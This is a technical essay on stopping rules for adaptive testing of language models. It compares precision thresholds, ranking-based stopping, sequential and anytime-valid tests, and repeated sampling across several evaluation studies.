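With σ² = 1, the reliability is I/(I + 1), which equals 1 − SE² if the standard error includes the information from the prior. The medical study used this formula to convert target reliabilities of 0.75, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 into standard error thresholds of 0.500, 0.447, 0.387, 0.316 and 0.224. *Computerized Adaptive Testing for Schizotypal Personality Disorder*, which describes a screening test for people, uses nearly the same values as the middle three thresholds.

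*Procedures to Develop a Computerized Adaptive Testing*, on a test of narcissistic personality, also writes the reliability formula as 1 − 1/I, and states that it requires abilities to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This version leaves out the prior. At 10 units of information the difference is trivial (0.900, against 0.909 with the prior), but below one unit the formula gives a negative reliability, which is impossible.

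The condition on the variance matters more. In the medical study, the abilities of the 38 language models, estimated from the full item bank, had a standard deviation of about 0.78 (calculated from the study's table). A threshold of 0.316 therefore gives a reliability of about 0.85 for that group instead of 0.90. The seven strongest models had abilities between 1.82 and 2.25, with a standard deviation of 0.17, so the reliability among them is only about 0.2. A test with a nominal reliability of 0.90 can thus be nearly useless for ranking the best models, which is often what people want to know.

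### Fixed length or fixed precision

The simplest rule is to stop every test after the same number of items. Hofmann and colleagues did this in their main experiments, with between 10 and 500 items per benchmark. This fixes the length of the test in advance, but the precision varies between models. For example, with 50 items that all have a discrimination of 1 and the same difficulty, the standard error (without the prior) is 0.28 for a model whose ability equals that difficulty and 0.44 for a model two units above it.

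An adaptive test can stop once the standard error falls below a threshold, which holds precision constant and lets the test length vary. Hofmann and colleagues tried this on successive training checkpoints of the language model OLMo1-7B. They set the threshold to the average gap in ability between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. HellaSwag tests took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway, so a fixed length would have used too many items early on or too few midway.

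Tying the threshold to a gap that matters is a good idea, but this choice is fairly lenient. If two models' abilities differ by exactly one standard error, and each estimate has that standard error, the test ranks them correctly about 76% of the time. A test can also stop once a ranking is settled, whatever the standard error.

#### Minimum and maximum lengths

Most precision rules have a minimum and a maximum test length. In ATLAS, Li and colleagues set a minimum of 30 items so that a few lucky guesses, or a few very informative items at the start, don't end a test too early. The maximum of 500 items keeps tests from running too long for models that the bank measures badly.

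The strongest and weakest examinees tend to reach the maximum number of items before their estimates are precise enough. *A Computerized Adaptive Test for the Knowledge of Effective Parenting Test–Internalizing Module* simulated 1,000 people taking a test of parenting knowledge with at most 18 items. With a standard error threshold of 0.50, 123 of them reached the maximum first, and all but two of these had abilities below −1 or above 1. Their standard errors averaged 0.55, still close to the target. With a threshold of 0.45, 282 people reached the maximum first.

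If the item bank is small, the test may not reach the precision threshold for any model. Li and colleagues also ran ATLAS separately on the subjects of MMLU, whose banks mostly have between 70 and 300 items. At a threshold of 0.1, the average test length in 18 subjects was 100.00 items, which suggests that every test stopped at a maximum of 100. In seven other subjects, including college chemistry with 77 items, every model answered the whole bank. The threshold did not determine test length in these 25 subjects, and results from such tests should include the standard error actually reached.

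#### Too little information left

The study of schizotypal personality disorder mentions another rule, which ends the test when no unused item would provide more than a set amount of information at the current ability estimate.

Suppose a strong model has a standard error of 0.35, and the best remaining items would each add 0.1 to the Fisher information. Reducing the standard error to 0.3 would take about 30 more items. A rule that requires at least 0.15 per item would stop the test immediately, and the evaluator could spend the money on other models or on writing harder items. However, models that are too strong for the bank would be left with larger standard errors. The rule also needs a minimum test length, because an early run of right answers can push the estimate into a region where no remaining item meets the threshold.

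### Why a settled estimate can still be wrong

It is tempting to stop when the estimate hardly moves from one answer to the next. One answer moves the posterior mode by approximately

$$\Delta\hat\theta\approx\frac{a\,(y-P)}{I+1}$$

The step in the ability estimate after a new answer is the slope contributed by that answer, divided by the total information including the prior. For a well-matched item with a = 1, the step is 0.5/(I + 1) up or down. That equals half the square of the standard error, so the steps shrink much faster than the standard error. When a step is down to 0.05, the standard error is still 0.32, so treating the last step as the likely error would understate the error by a factor of six.

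The steps also become small when the remaining items are uninformative, even if little is known about the model. Suppose a model's estimate is 1.5 after answers worth 2 units of information, with a standard error of 0.58, and all the remaining items have a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of −1.5. The model has a 95% chance of solving each one, so a right answer raises the estimate by only 0.016. Ten right answers would raise it by about 0.14 and lower the standard error only to 0.54. A rule that stops at changes below 0.02 would end this test after the first right answer. The estimate barely changes because the model was already expected to solve these items, as it would be if its true ability were 2.5.

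*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a more careful stopping rule, used in Pilditch's program *optstop* from the UK AI Security Institute. The program gives a model benchmark items in random order, often several times each, and estimates its average score. It doesn't estimate ability or use a calibrated item bank. It stops when the interval that contains the score with 97% probability is narrower than a chosen width, by default 5 percentage points.

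When reaching the requested interval width would take too many answers, the program can fall back on a change-based rule. It fits a straight line to the recent interval widths and stops if the line is nearly flat. It must have calculated at least four of these slopes before it can stop, and it continues if they are becoming steeper. Tracking the width is better than tracking the estimate because the width measures uncertainty. But a flat line means only that more data of the same kind would help little. The interval can still be wider than the user asked for, so it matters which of the two rules ended a run.

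Early stopping could do the most harm after a run of failures. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in a hundred attempts, the first few dozen answers may all be failures, and the interval around zero will be narrow. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the threshold, and requires the line to be five times flatter. An adaptive ability test has no such safeguard. It also seldom gives a weak model very hard items, so it is poorly suited to finding rare successes.

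### How the range of the bank sets the length

The medical study chose its stopping rule by simulation before testing any language model. It simulated 3,600 examinees, with abilities spread evenly from −3.5 to 3.5, under 12 stopping rules, running each rule once with adaptive (maximum-information) selection and once with random selection. Reaching a standard error of 0.316 took an average of 58 items with adaptive selection and 89 with random selection. At a fixed length of 50 items, the root mean squared error (RMSE) was 0.40 with adaptive selection and 0.51 with random selection.

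Stopping early accounts for most of the reduction in test length. Even with random selection, it cuts the test by 97%, from the bank's 2,815 items to 89. Choosing items adaptively shortens the test by another third, to 58. This further advantage is modest because the items are so alike, with standard deviations of 0.20 in difficulty and 0.08 in discrimination.

At the loosest threshold, a standard error of 0.5, the RMSE was 0.72, well above the threshold. Shrinkage explains most of the difference. A standard error of 0.5 means 3 units of information from the answers and 1 from the prior, so the prior pulls each estimate about a quarter of the way to 0. For an examinee with an ability of 3.5, this pull alone causes an error of nearly 0.9. Combining the pull with random error over all the simulated abilities gives an expected RMSE of about 0.68, close to the observed value.

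The estimates at this threshold still correlated at 0.96 with the true abilities, and the study describes the balance between precision and cost as "optimal". The correlation is high mainly because the simulated abilities varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.1. In a group with a standard deviation of 1, the same precision would give a correlation of about 0.87. At a threshold of 0.316, the study's overall choice, the correlation in such a group would be 0.95 instead of the reported 0.988.

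One of the study's reasons for preferring 0.316, that the average bias was smaller than with the full bank, is also weak. In a group that is symmetrical around 0, the errors from shrinkage cancel out, so we would expect an average bias near zero even if individual estimates were badly biased.

The study then tested 38 language models. The published article says the study used the stopping rule chosen in the simulation, and an earlier version gives the threshold as 0.3. The tests averaged 37 items, or 1.3% of the bank, and the ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank. The average time per model fell from 6.9 hours to 8.4 minutes, and the average number of tokens fell from 1.77 million to about 30,000. The article's headline saving, from about $1,475 to under $5 per model, is a projection for Med-HALT, a public medical benchmark with 59,254 questions that would first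 have to be calibrated for adaptive testing.

The lengths ran from 23 items to 73. Four models show the pattern.

| Model | Full-bank ability | Items in adaptive test | Right in adaptive test | Right in full bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 2.25 | 73 | 90% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 1.29 | 38 | 79% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.25 | 23 | 57% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.79 | 29 | 34% | 32% |

Tests were shortest for models with abilities near the middle of the bank's difficulty range and longer for models on either side. An average item provides 0.25 units of information about GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose ability is 0.25, but only 0.09 about o1, whose ability is 2.25. If the standard error counts the prior, reaching a threshold of 0.316 takes 9 units from the items, or about 36 average items for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 105 for o1. Both models needed fewer because the program could pick steeper and somewhat harder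 items, but the ratio between their test lengths was similar.

The last two columns show how little the test could adapt. If the bank covered a wide range of difficulty, each model would solve roughly half of the items it was given. Here every model solved about the same share as in the full bank, because the bank has almost no items hard enough for o1 or easy enough for the smallest Qwen model. The stopping rule made up for the unsuitable items by giving o1 more of them, which works as long as the bank is large.

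### When the minimum length takes over

Li and colleagues ran ATLAS at three thresholds. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) relative to the ability estimated from the full item bank, with the average number of items in brackets. WinoGrande is a set of sentences in which the model has to work out what a pronoun refers to.

| Benchmark | SE ≤ 0.1 | SE ≤ 0.2 | SE ≤ 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
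| WinoGrande | 0.155 (70) | 0.166 (37) | 0.179 (32) |
| TruthfulQA | 0.064 (48) | 0.073 (30) | 0.071 (30) |
| HellaSwag | 0.157 (41) | 0.163 (30) | 0.165 (30) |
| GSM8K | 0.150 (70) | 0.177 (36) | 0.173 (31) |
| ARC | 0.084 (89) | 0.120 (35) | 0.117 (30) |

On TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, tests at the two looser thresholds averaged the minimum length of 30 items. Nearly all of them had met the threshold earlier and continued only to reach the minimum. They were in effect fixed-length tests, and the small differences between the two columns come from the random draw among the five most informative items. The same is true of ARC at 0.3. For these benchmarks, the results can't show how many items a standard error of 0.3 would require or how large the errors would be, because the tests' calculated standard errors were already below 0.3 when they stopped.

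Tightening the threshold to 0.1 reduced the error on ARC by about 30%. On WinoGrande, moving from the loosest to the strictest threshold more than doubled the number of items but reduced the error by only 13%. If all the error were random, it should have fallen by about a third.

### Reported error and observed error

If errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation SE, their average size is

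$$\text{MAE}=SE\cdot\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80\,SE$$

A test that stops at 0.1 should therefore have an MAE of about 0.08. The errors for TruthfulQA (0.064) and ARC (0.084) are in line with this figure, but those for HellaSwag (0.157), WinoGrande (0.155) and GSM8K (0.150) are about twice as large. The full-bank estimate also has a small error, but it includes the short test's answers, so the expected gap is slightly smaller, if anything. This comparison is calculated from the table above and does not appear in the paper.

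#### The choice of estimator

Part of the gap comes from comparing a posterior mean with a weighted likelihood estimate. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with posterior means on both sides. At the threshold of 0.1, the MAE on HellaSwag fell from 0.157 to 0.087, close to the expected 0.08. It fell only to 0.136 on WinoGrande and 0.138 on GSM8K. The difference in estimators therefore accounts for most of the excess on HellaSwag but little of it on the other two.

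The size of the effect on HellaSwag is surprising, because a prior should have almost no influence on an estimate from 5,600 answers. In the MMLU subjects where every model answered the whole bank, the short test and the reference used the same items, so the difference between them should come from the estimators alone. That difference was between 0.02 and 0.03, which gives a sense of the effect's usual size.

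A few models with very large differences would explain the HellaSwag result, and the spread of the errors supports this. Multiplying the published uncertainty of each average by the square root of the number of tested models gives the standard deviation of the individual errors. On HellaSwag it is about 0.20, whereas normally distributed errors with the same average would have a standard deviation of 0.12. It drops to 0.10 when posterior means are used on both sides of the comparison. The models with large differences may be very weak, with answers so close to guesses that they give little information about how weak the models are.

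On WinoGrande the standard deviation is even larger, about 0.27, and changing the estimator hardly reduces it. Some of these models may have reached the maximum of 500 items without meeting the threshold, but at most 8.5% of the tests can have been that long, since the average was 70 items and the minimum was 30.

#### Overstated information

The standard error is too small if the items are less informative than their estimated parameters imply. To reach a standard error of 0.1 on HellaSwag in 41 items, the average item has to provide 2.4 units of information. Even if each item's difficulty matches the model's ability exactly and there is no guessing floor, that requires a discrimination above 3. The corresponding discrimination for WinoGrande is 2.4. Calibration is most likely to have overestimated discrimination for items this steep.

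Ordinary sampling error in the calibration is probably too small to explain a factor of two, which would require the estimated test information to be about four times the true value. In simulations by Olea and colleagues, calibrating on 500 people inflated the information by at most about 40%, and ATLAS used several thousand models for calibration.

The form of the response model looks more important. Li and colleagues ran ATLAS again with a 2PL model, and at the threshold of 0.1 the tests grew from 70 items to 198 on WinoGrande and from 41 to 81 on HellaSwag. Removing the guessing floor should have shortened the tests, because it raises an item's information for given a and b. The 3PL fit must therefore have assigned much steeper curves to the same items. The standard error thus depends heavily on the assumed response model, which the test itself does not check. The longer 2PL tests on WinoGrande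 had a smaller MAE, 0.121, but that is still about 50% above the expected value.

#### Dependence between items

The standard error would also be too small if local independence were violated. Li and colleagues checked for this with Yen's Q3, the correlation between two items' answers after removing the effect of ability. The average Q3 was near zero, and Q3 was above the usual limit of 0.20 for 0.8% of item pairs on WinoGrande, 0.2% on GSM8K and 2.1% on TruthfulQA.

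These figures do not match the pattern of errors, since TruthfulQA has the most dependent pairs but the smallest error. However, they cover all pairs in the bank, while an adaptive test uses a non-random subset of the items. For 70 equally informative items, an average leftover correlation of about 0.04 would double the true standard error. Nobody has reported Q3 for the items that ATLAS actually chose, so dependence remains a possible but unproven cause on WinoGrande and GSM8K. Overstated information from the 3PL fit is a better supported explanation.

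#### Errors that are too small

The medical study has the opposite discrepancy. Its tests stopped at a standard error of about 0.3, so the RMSE against the full bank should have been about 0.3 or slightly larger, but it was 0.150. With 38 models, an RMSE that low is very unlikely to arise by chance if the standard error is right. The prior should also have pulled the strongest models below their full-bank estimates, but the top eight models in the table, from o1 to MiniMax-M1, all had adaptive estimates above their full-bank ones. Both findings add to the doubts about the study's results table.

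#### Checking a threshold

Pilditch states that the threshold in optstop is a target for precision and does not guarantee accuracy. In nine validation runs with 200 items and 10 repetitions each, the program would have needed 57% to 97% fewer answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting scores differed from those of the full runs by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most. In a separate simulation with known success rates, however, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

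Checking the standard error after every answer adds another complication, because reliable early stopping requires a valid sequential rule, as Ling and colleagues note. Pilditch defends the practice by arguing that a Bayesian posterior depends only on the prior and the answers, so the reason for stopping does not change it. This is correct if the response model and the prior are right. But if the discriminations are overstated, the estimate looks more precise than it is and the test stops too early.

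An evaluator can check the reported standard error by giving a few dozen models both the adaptive test and the full bank, then comparing it with the typical difference between the two estimates. On WinoGrande, the ATLAS results suggest roughly doubling the reported standard error. Lowering the stopping threshold further would help little there, because the extra items brought the two estimates only slightly closer together.

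## Stopping when a ranking or decision is settled

Evaluators often care more about which model is better than about each model's exact ability. A precision threshold is a poor stopping rule for that purpose. Suppose three models have estimated abilities of 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0, and every test runs until the standard error is 0.3. The third model gets far more items than are needed to rank it last, while the other two are still too close to separate.

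Balkır and colleagues turn two ability estimates into a probability that the first model is better:

$$P(\theta_1>\theta_2)=\Phi\left(\frac{\hat\theta_1-\hat\theta_2}{\sqrt{SE_1^2+SE_2^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and the denominator is the standard error of the difference, which is 0.424 in the example. The top two models differ by 0.1, so the fraction is 0.24 and the probability is only 59%. The second and third models differ by 1.9, so the probability is more than 99.99%.

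Two models with equal standard errors can be ranked with 97.5% confidence when each standard error is at most 0.36 times the gap between their ability estimates. With well-matched items of discrimination 1, this takes about 9 items per model for a gap of 1.9, 31 for a gap of 1, and 3,100 for a gap of 0.1. If both standard errors are reported at half their true size, as those of ATLAS on WinoGrande seem to be, a reported confidence of 97.5% is really about 84%.

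Hofmann and colleagues took a step towards this kind of stopping rule when they set the standard error threshold for OLMo1-7B's checkpoints to the average gap between neighbouring models. At that threshold, two models one gap apart have a 76% chance of being ordered correctly. Raising the chance to 97.5% would take 7.7 times the information. On HellaSwag, the tests would grow from about 20 items to 150 early in training and from 80 to 600 midway, even if the extra items were as informative as the first ones. Each checkpoint's test also stops based on its own standard error, whether or not another model is close to it in ability.

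### A ranker that concentrates on close rivals

Balkır and colleagues test several models together and let the current ranking decide which one gets the next item. Their program works as follows:

1. It gives every model 10 warm-up items, chosen by maximum information.
2. It sorts the models by estimated ability and computes the pairwise probability for each pair of neighbours.
3. It lists the pairs in which neither order has reached the required probability. The models in those pairs are the candidates for the next item.
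4. It picks the candidate with the most uncertainty to remove per unit of cost.
5. It gives that model its most informative unused item, updates the ability estimate and returns to step 2.
6. It stops when every pair of neighbours is settled or the budget is spent. It can then report the unsettled pairs as ties.

For a 95% confidence level, the written description requires a probability of 97.5% in step 3, but the pseudocode requires only 95%. The lower threshold would allow twice as many false claims about tied models.

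The value that the program computes in step 4 is

$$\text{value}_m=\frac{SE_m^2}{(n_m+1)\,c_m}$$

where n is the number of items that model m has answered and c is its cost per item. The formula has a simple justification. If the next item is as informative as the average one so far, it reduces SE² by exactly SE²/(n + 1). When one model costs ten times as much per item as its rival, the rule ends up giving the cheaper model about √10, or 3.2, times as many items. This is also the split that minimises the uncertainty of the difference for a given budget.

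### Results on 21 models

Balkır and colleagues tested the ranker on five datasets, using 21 models from six families. Some datasets had more than one scoring method, so there were nine combinations of dataset and scoring method. BioLaySumm asks for plain-language summaries of biomedical articles, and FLORES asks for translations, here from Turkish to English. In each of five rounds, they held out four models for ranking and calibrated the items on the other 17. The budget was equivalent to 20 items per model.

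They compared the ranker with two alternatives at the same cost. One gave random items to random models. The other gave every model the same 15 to 21 items, chosen because their scores correlated best with overall performance in calibration. The table shows how well each ranking agreed with the one from the full dataset (Kendall's τ) and the share of pairs that were tied.

| Dataset and score | τ, adaptive | τ, random | τ, fixed subset | Ties, adaptive | Ties, full data |
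|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLaySumm, ROUGE-L | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 13% | 3% |
| BioLaySumm, BERTScore | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 40% | 13% |
| BioLaySumm, readability | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 37% | 17% |
| GovReport, ROUGE-L | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 18% | 10% |
| TruthfulQA, model as judge | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 79% | 47% |
| TruthfulQA, BERTScore | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 98% | 73% |
| FLORES, BLEU | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 59% | 30% |
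| FLORES, COMET | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 54% | 37% |
| Nemotron-PII, F1 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 61% | 7% |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 51% | 26% |

The ranker used 2% of the items that a full evaluation of the four models would take. Four models form six pairs, so the ranker's τ of 0.75 means that it put an average of 0.75 pairs per ranking in the wrong order. Random sampling misordered 1.1 pairs on average, and the fixed subset 0.9. The ranker's advantage over random sampling is fairly clear, but its advantage over the fixed subset is unclear, because the subset did better on four of the nine combinations and there were only five groups of models.

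When the ranker placed one model above another, it was right 99% of the time. But it ranked only about half of the pairs, and it reported nearly twice as many ties as the full data did. Much of this was due to the tight budget. The pairwise rule would have needed about 30 to 100 items per model to finish, so most runs reached the budget limit first. A tie here means there was too little evidence to rank the two models, which may still differ widely. On Nemotron-PII, where items discriminate poorly, 61% of pairs were ties, compared with only 7% on the full data.

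Balkır and colleagues also tested how much stopping early lowered τ. They gave all four models in a group as many items as the ranker had given its most-tested model. Compared with these longer tests, the ranker used 32% fewer items and cost 39% less, but its τ was 0.03 lower (0.75 against 0.78). Most of that loss came from FLORES with COMET scores. On three combinations the longer tests had a lower τ even though they included all the ranker's items, so differences of a few hundredths are probably noise. The comparison somewhat favors the ranker, because every model in the longer tests gets as many items as the most-tested one. A fixed-length test with the same total cost as the ranker would be harder to beat.

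The fixed subset looked riskier in the test on three models from families absent from calibration. Its τ averaged 0.63, compared with 0.76 for the ranker and 0.58 for random sampling. The subset ranked the three new models perfectly on five combinations but put them in nearly reverse order on both TruthfulQA scores (−0.27 and −0.33), where the ranker reached 0.57 and 0.87. On BioLaySumm with BERTScore, the ranker did badly, reaching 0.33 while the subset reached a perfect 1.00. The test shows that a fixed subset can fail on a new family, but with only three models it gives little evidence of how often.

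### Errors add up over pairs and looks

A ranking of M models has M − 1 pairs of neighbours, and each pair is a separate chance to make a false claim. If all the models are equally good and the chance is 5% per pair, the chance of at least one false claim is roughly

$$1-0.95^{M-1}$$

If each comparison between neighbours in the ranking has a 5% chance of error and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 18.5% for five models and 64% for 21. Balkır and colleagues mention the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many comparisons, but warn that it could cancel much of the reduction in items gained by stopping early. The plain Bonferroni correction would divide the 5% among the four neighbouring pairs in a five-model ranking. Each difference would then have to exceed 2.50 standard errors instead of 1.96, which takes about 62% more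 items.

Checking the results after every item also raises the error rate, because each check is another chance to stop on a lucky streak. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, measured this in a simulation with six equally accurate models and 2,000 items. Standard methods that already correct for the number of pairs produced false claims in 3.3% to 3.6% of runs when the results were checked once, at a planned point, which is within the intended 5%. With 200 checks, the rate rose to 30% for one statistical test and 51% for another.

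Balkır and colleagues' ranker also checks after every item, but its budget of 20 items per model keeps the number of checks small. The risk of a false separation grows if an evaluator keeps extending the budget until a close pair separates. With unlimited items, two equally good models would eventually cross any fixed threshold for separating them.

### Looks planned in advance

Doctors running clinical trials have long faced the same problem, because they want to end a trial early if a treatment clearly works. A common solution is to decide in advance how many times to check the data and to require stronger evidence at each check than a single test would need. With five checks, Pocock's method requires a difference of more than 2.41 standard errors to stop at any of them, which keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%.

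In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied this method to the Open VLM Leaderboard, which ranks models that handle both images and text. They compared the models in 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50, using batches of 100 items and no calibrated items or ability estimates. When two models differed by more than 2 percentage points, the test usually skipped at least 60% of the items. Pairs closer than 1.2 points typically needed the whole benchmark.

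They then added an *equivalence margin* of 2 points, which lets the test stop once it is clear that any difference is smaller than that. Close pairs now finished much sooner. A tie of this kind is evidence that the two models score about the same, unlike the ties that Balkır and colleagues' ranker reports when its budget runs out. The margin also suits decisions about replacing a model in production, where a gain of 0.1 points may not justify the switch. When they tested only whether a new model was at least 2 points better, the test used 63% of the items on average.

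Arviv and colleagues report that their method separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 items. The sequential test could continue to the end of the benchmark, so the comparison does not hold the number of items constant. The method controls the error for one pair at a time, so a ranking of many models needs a further correction.

### Stopping at any time

Khosravi and Huo remove the need to plan the looks. They measure the evidence that model A is better than model B as the wealth of an imaginary gambler, who starts with one unit and stakes a fixed fraction λ on A outscoring B on each item:

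$$W_t=W_{t-1}\left(1+\lambda\,(x_{A,t}-x_{B,t})\right)$$

The scores x are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With λ = 0.25, an item that only A solves multiplies the wealth by 1.25, and one that only B solves multiplies it by 0.75. Items that both or neither solve leave it unchanged. If A is no better than B and the items come in random order from a large population, the wealth cannot grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it *ever* reaches 1/α is then at most α. For α = 5%, an evaluator can check the wealth after every item and declare A better once it reaches 20. Fourteen items in a row that only A solves would be enough. On a finite benchmark, the formula needs an adjustment for the items already used.

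Statisticians call a method with this property *anytime-valid*. To cover a whole leaderboard, Khosravi and Huo start with a list of all possible orderings of the models. They remove an ordering when the average wealth of the claims it contradicts reaches 1/α, and they report only the claims that hold in every remaining ordering. The chance of ever making a false claim about any pair is then at most α. In the simulation with six equal models and 200 looks, it was 1.6%.

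The evaluation of each model can stop once the decision about that model is settled. Using published results for 395 models, Khosravi and Huo identified the top three on MMLU with 6.2% of the full evaluation, because most models were far from the top and dropped out early. Identifying the top three among only the twenty best models took 31%. A complete ranking requires more evaluation. Halfway through the benchmark, the method had established half of the true differences among those twenty on MMLU, 2% on WinoGrande and none on ARC. These samples are far larger than the few dozen items used in an adaptive test.

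### What a Bayesian probability guarantees

Like Pilditch's program optstop, the pairwise formula relies on the Bayesian argument that the reason for stopping does not change the posterior. If the prior and the response model are right, about 97.5% of all the pairs that a test declares settled at 97.5% are in the right order. This guarantee is an average over the models that the prior describes, whereas an anytime-valid bound holds for every individual pair, including two models that are exactly equal. A smooth prior on ability assigns probability zero to exact equality, so the Bayesian guarantee does not cover the case in which repeated looks do the most harm.

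The difference matters most for closely matched models. Balkır and colleagues start with a very wide prior (variance 25), which implies that large gaps between models are common. But the abilities of the seven best models in the medical study had a standard deviation of only 0.17. Suppose two models from such a group reach a pairwise probability of 97.5% with standard errors of 0.3. Under a prior that matched the group, the probability would be about 83%, because a large apparent gap between closely matched models is more likely to be due to chance.

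Optstop is more limited because it does not test which model is better. Pilditch also warns that choosing items adaptively may violate the program's assumption that items come in random order, and so make the stopping decision less reliable.

### Guarantees when the items are adaptive

Khosravi and Huo's method does not cover adaptive selection either, because it needs all the models still under test to answer the same items. Other researchers allow some adaptivity by drawing items at random with unequal but known probabilities. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, estimate a model's score on N items from each new answer y as

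$$S=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i+\frac{y_I-p_I}{N\,q_I}$$

where p is a predicted chance of success, I is the item drawn and q is the probability with which it was drawn. Suppose the predictions for 1,000 items average 0.70. The program draws an item with p = 0.6 and q = 0.002, and the model solves it. The estimate from this one answer is 0.70 + 0.4/2 = 0.90. Single estimates vary a lot, but their average is correct even if the predictions are poor. A betting argument like Khosravi and Huo's then gives an interval for the score that is valid at any time.

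This method requires every item to have some chance of selection. Hofmann and colleagues always take the single most informative item, and ATLAS draws from the top five, so neither meets this requirement. Very small probabilities also cause problems, because an item that is rarely selected can produce an enormous correction, so the gambler has to bet cautiously. For this reason, uniform sampling sometimes beat the adaptive rules in Hsu and Shekhar's experiments on synthetic data.

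*CELEUS* (2026) uses a similar correction and reports reaching its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer evaluated items than competing methods. It needs the tested model's output on every item before it starts, so it reduces the grading but not the number of items the model must answer. Two other papers apply anytime-valid stopping to human judgments. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) picks prompts adaptively and stops when the evidence for either of two models is strong enough. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) tests whether an update made a model better, worse or no different within a set tolerance.

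An ordinary adaptive test can use Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, as an anytime-valid rule for deciding whether a model exceeds a given ability, provided the response model is correct. To test whether a model is above 0.7, for example, the program divides the likelihood of its answers at an ability of 1.3 by their likelihood at 0.7. If the true ability is 0.7 or lower, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. With 2PL items of discrimination 1.5 and difficulty 1, each right answer multiplies the ratio by 1.57 and each wrong one divides it by the same number, so the test can declare the model above 0.7 once it has seven more right answers than wrong ones. The program may choose items by any rule based on earlier answers, because the selection probabilities cancel out of the ratio. Errors in the item parameters still affect the ratio, and overestimated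 discriminations can make it reach 20 too easily.

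## Excluding items already used, and items too similar to them

Every stopping rule treats each answer as new evidence, but the selection rule does not ensure that it is. An item's information depends only on its parameters and the current ability estimate, so its calculated information can remain high after the model has answered it.

In the five-item bank, the model has solved B and missed C, and its estimated ability is 0.37. C still has the highest information at that estimate (0.69), followed by B (0.56) and E, the best unused item (0.30). A program that always selected the item with the most information would select C again, and a deterministic model would miss it again. Counting the second miss would lower the estimate to 0.22 and the standard error from 0.67 to 0.61, although the repeated answer adds no new evidence. The program would then select C a third time, go back to B, and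 keep switching between the two. After about 20 answers, the standard error would fall below 0.3 and the test would end without using A, D or E.

Adaptive tests keep a list of used items and choose only from the rest. *S2A3* (Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the Duolingo English Test, an online language exam, that deletes each item from the examinee's pool after asking it. A program that sends items in batches also has to exclude those still waiting for an answer.

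### Sampling one item several times

Repeating an item makes sense when a model samples its output at a non-zero temperature, because repeated answers show the model's pass rate on the item. Pilditch's program optstop samples items repeatedly for this reason. Pilditch sets one precision threshold for a single item's pass rate and another for the average over a group of items, so sampling can stop on one item while the rest of the group continues. An evaluator may want a precise pass rate for a single item if it is a dangerous task, but with a pass rate near 50%, it takes about 1,900 samples to get a 97% interval 5 percentage points wide.

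More samples cannot replace more items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average score into an item part and a sampling part. With n items, each answered K times, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\frac{E[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

Here x is the model's pass rate on an item, and σ² is the variance of single answers around that pass rate. Extra samples per item shrink only the E[σ²] term, while extra items shrink both terms. In Miller's example, pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) = 1/12 and E[σ²] = 1/6. With a budget of 100 answers, asking 100 items once each gives a standard error of 5.0 percentage points. Asking 25 items four times each gives 7.1 points, and asking 10 items ten times each gives 10.0. Even unlimited samples of those 10 items would leave a standard error of 9.1 points.

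Measurements on MMLU support the same conclusion. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance. A plan that used two thirds of its calls for repeats had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of one that spread them over more items and prompts.

Lowering the temperature to zero does not help either. In Miller's example, the model would then always solve the true-or-false items whose pass rate had been above one half and always miss the others. The variance of a single answer would still be 1/4, but all of it would come from differences between items, which repeating an item cannot reduce. A temperature of zero also does not ensure identical answers. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) points to rounding differences in the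 computation and to providers who update a model without notice.

An adaptive test knows the difficulty of its items, so it has already accounted for part of the variation between them. But a model may still always solve one item and always miss another of the same difficulty. Let r be the correlation between two answers to the same item, once ability and the item's parameters are taken into account. Then K answers to one item are worth

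$$\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\,r}$$

answers to different items. For a deterministic model r is 1, so any number of repeats is worth one answer. If r is 1/3, repeats can never be worth more than three. When r is unknown, the safe choice is to average the repeats and enter the result as a single answer. A model that solves an item on 7 of 10 tries gets y = 0.7 in the likelihood equation, which works for fractions as well. This wastes a little information but does not overstate it.

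### Near-duplicates and shared templates

Excluding used items by identifier does not exclude the same question under another identifier. Land and Bikel found errors from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro that reappeared in later benchmarks, sometimes across many generated variants. A bank that pools several benchmarks may therefore hold the same question more than once.

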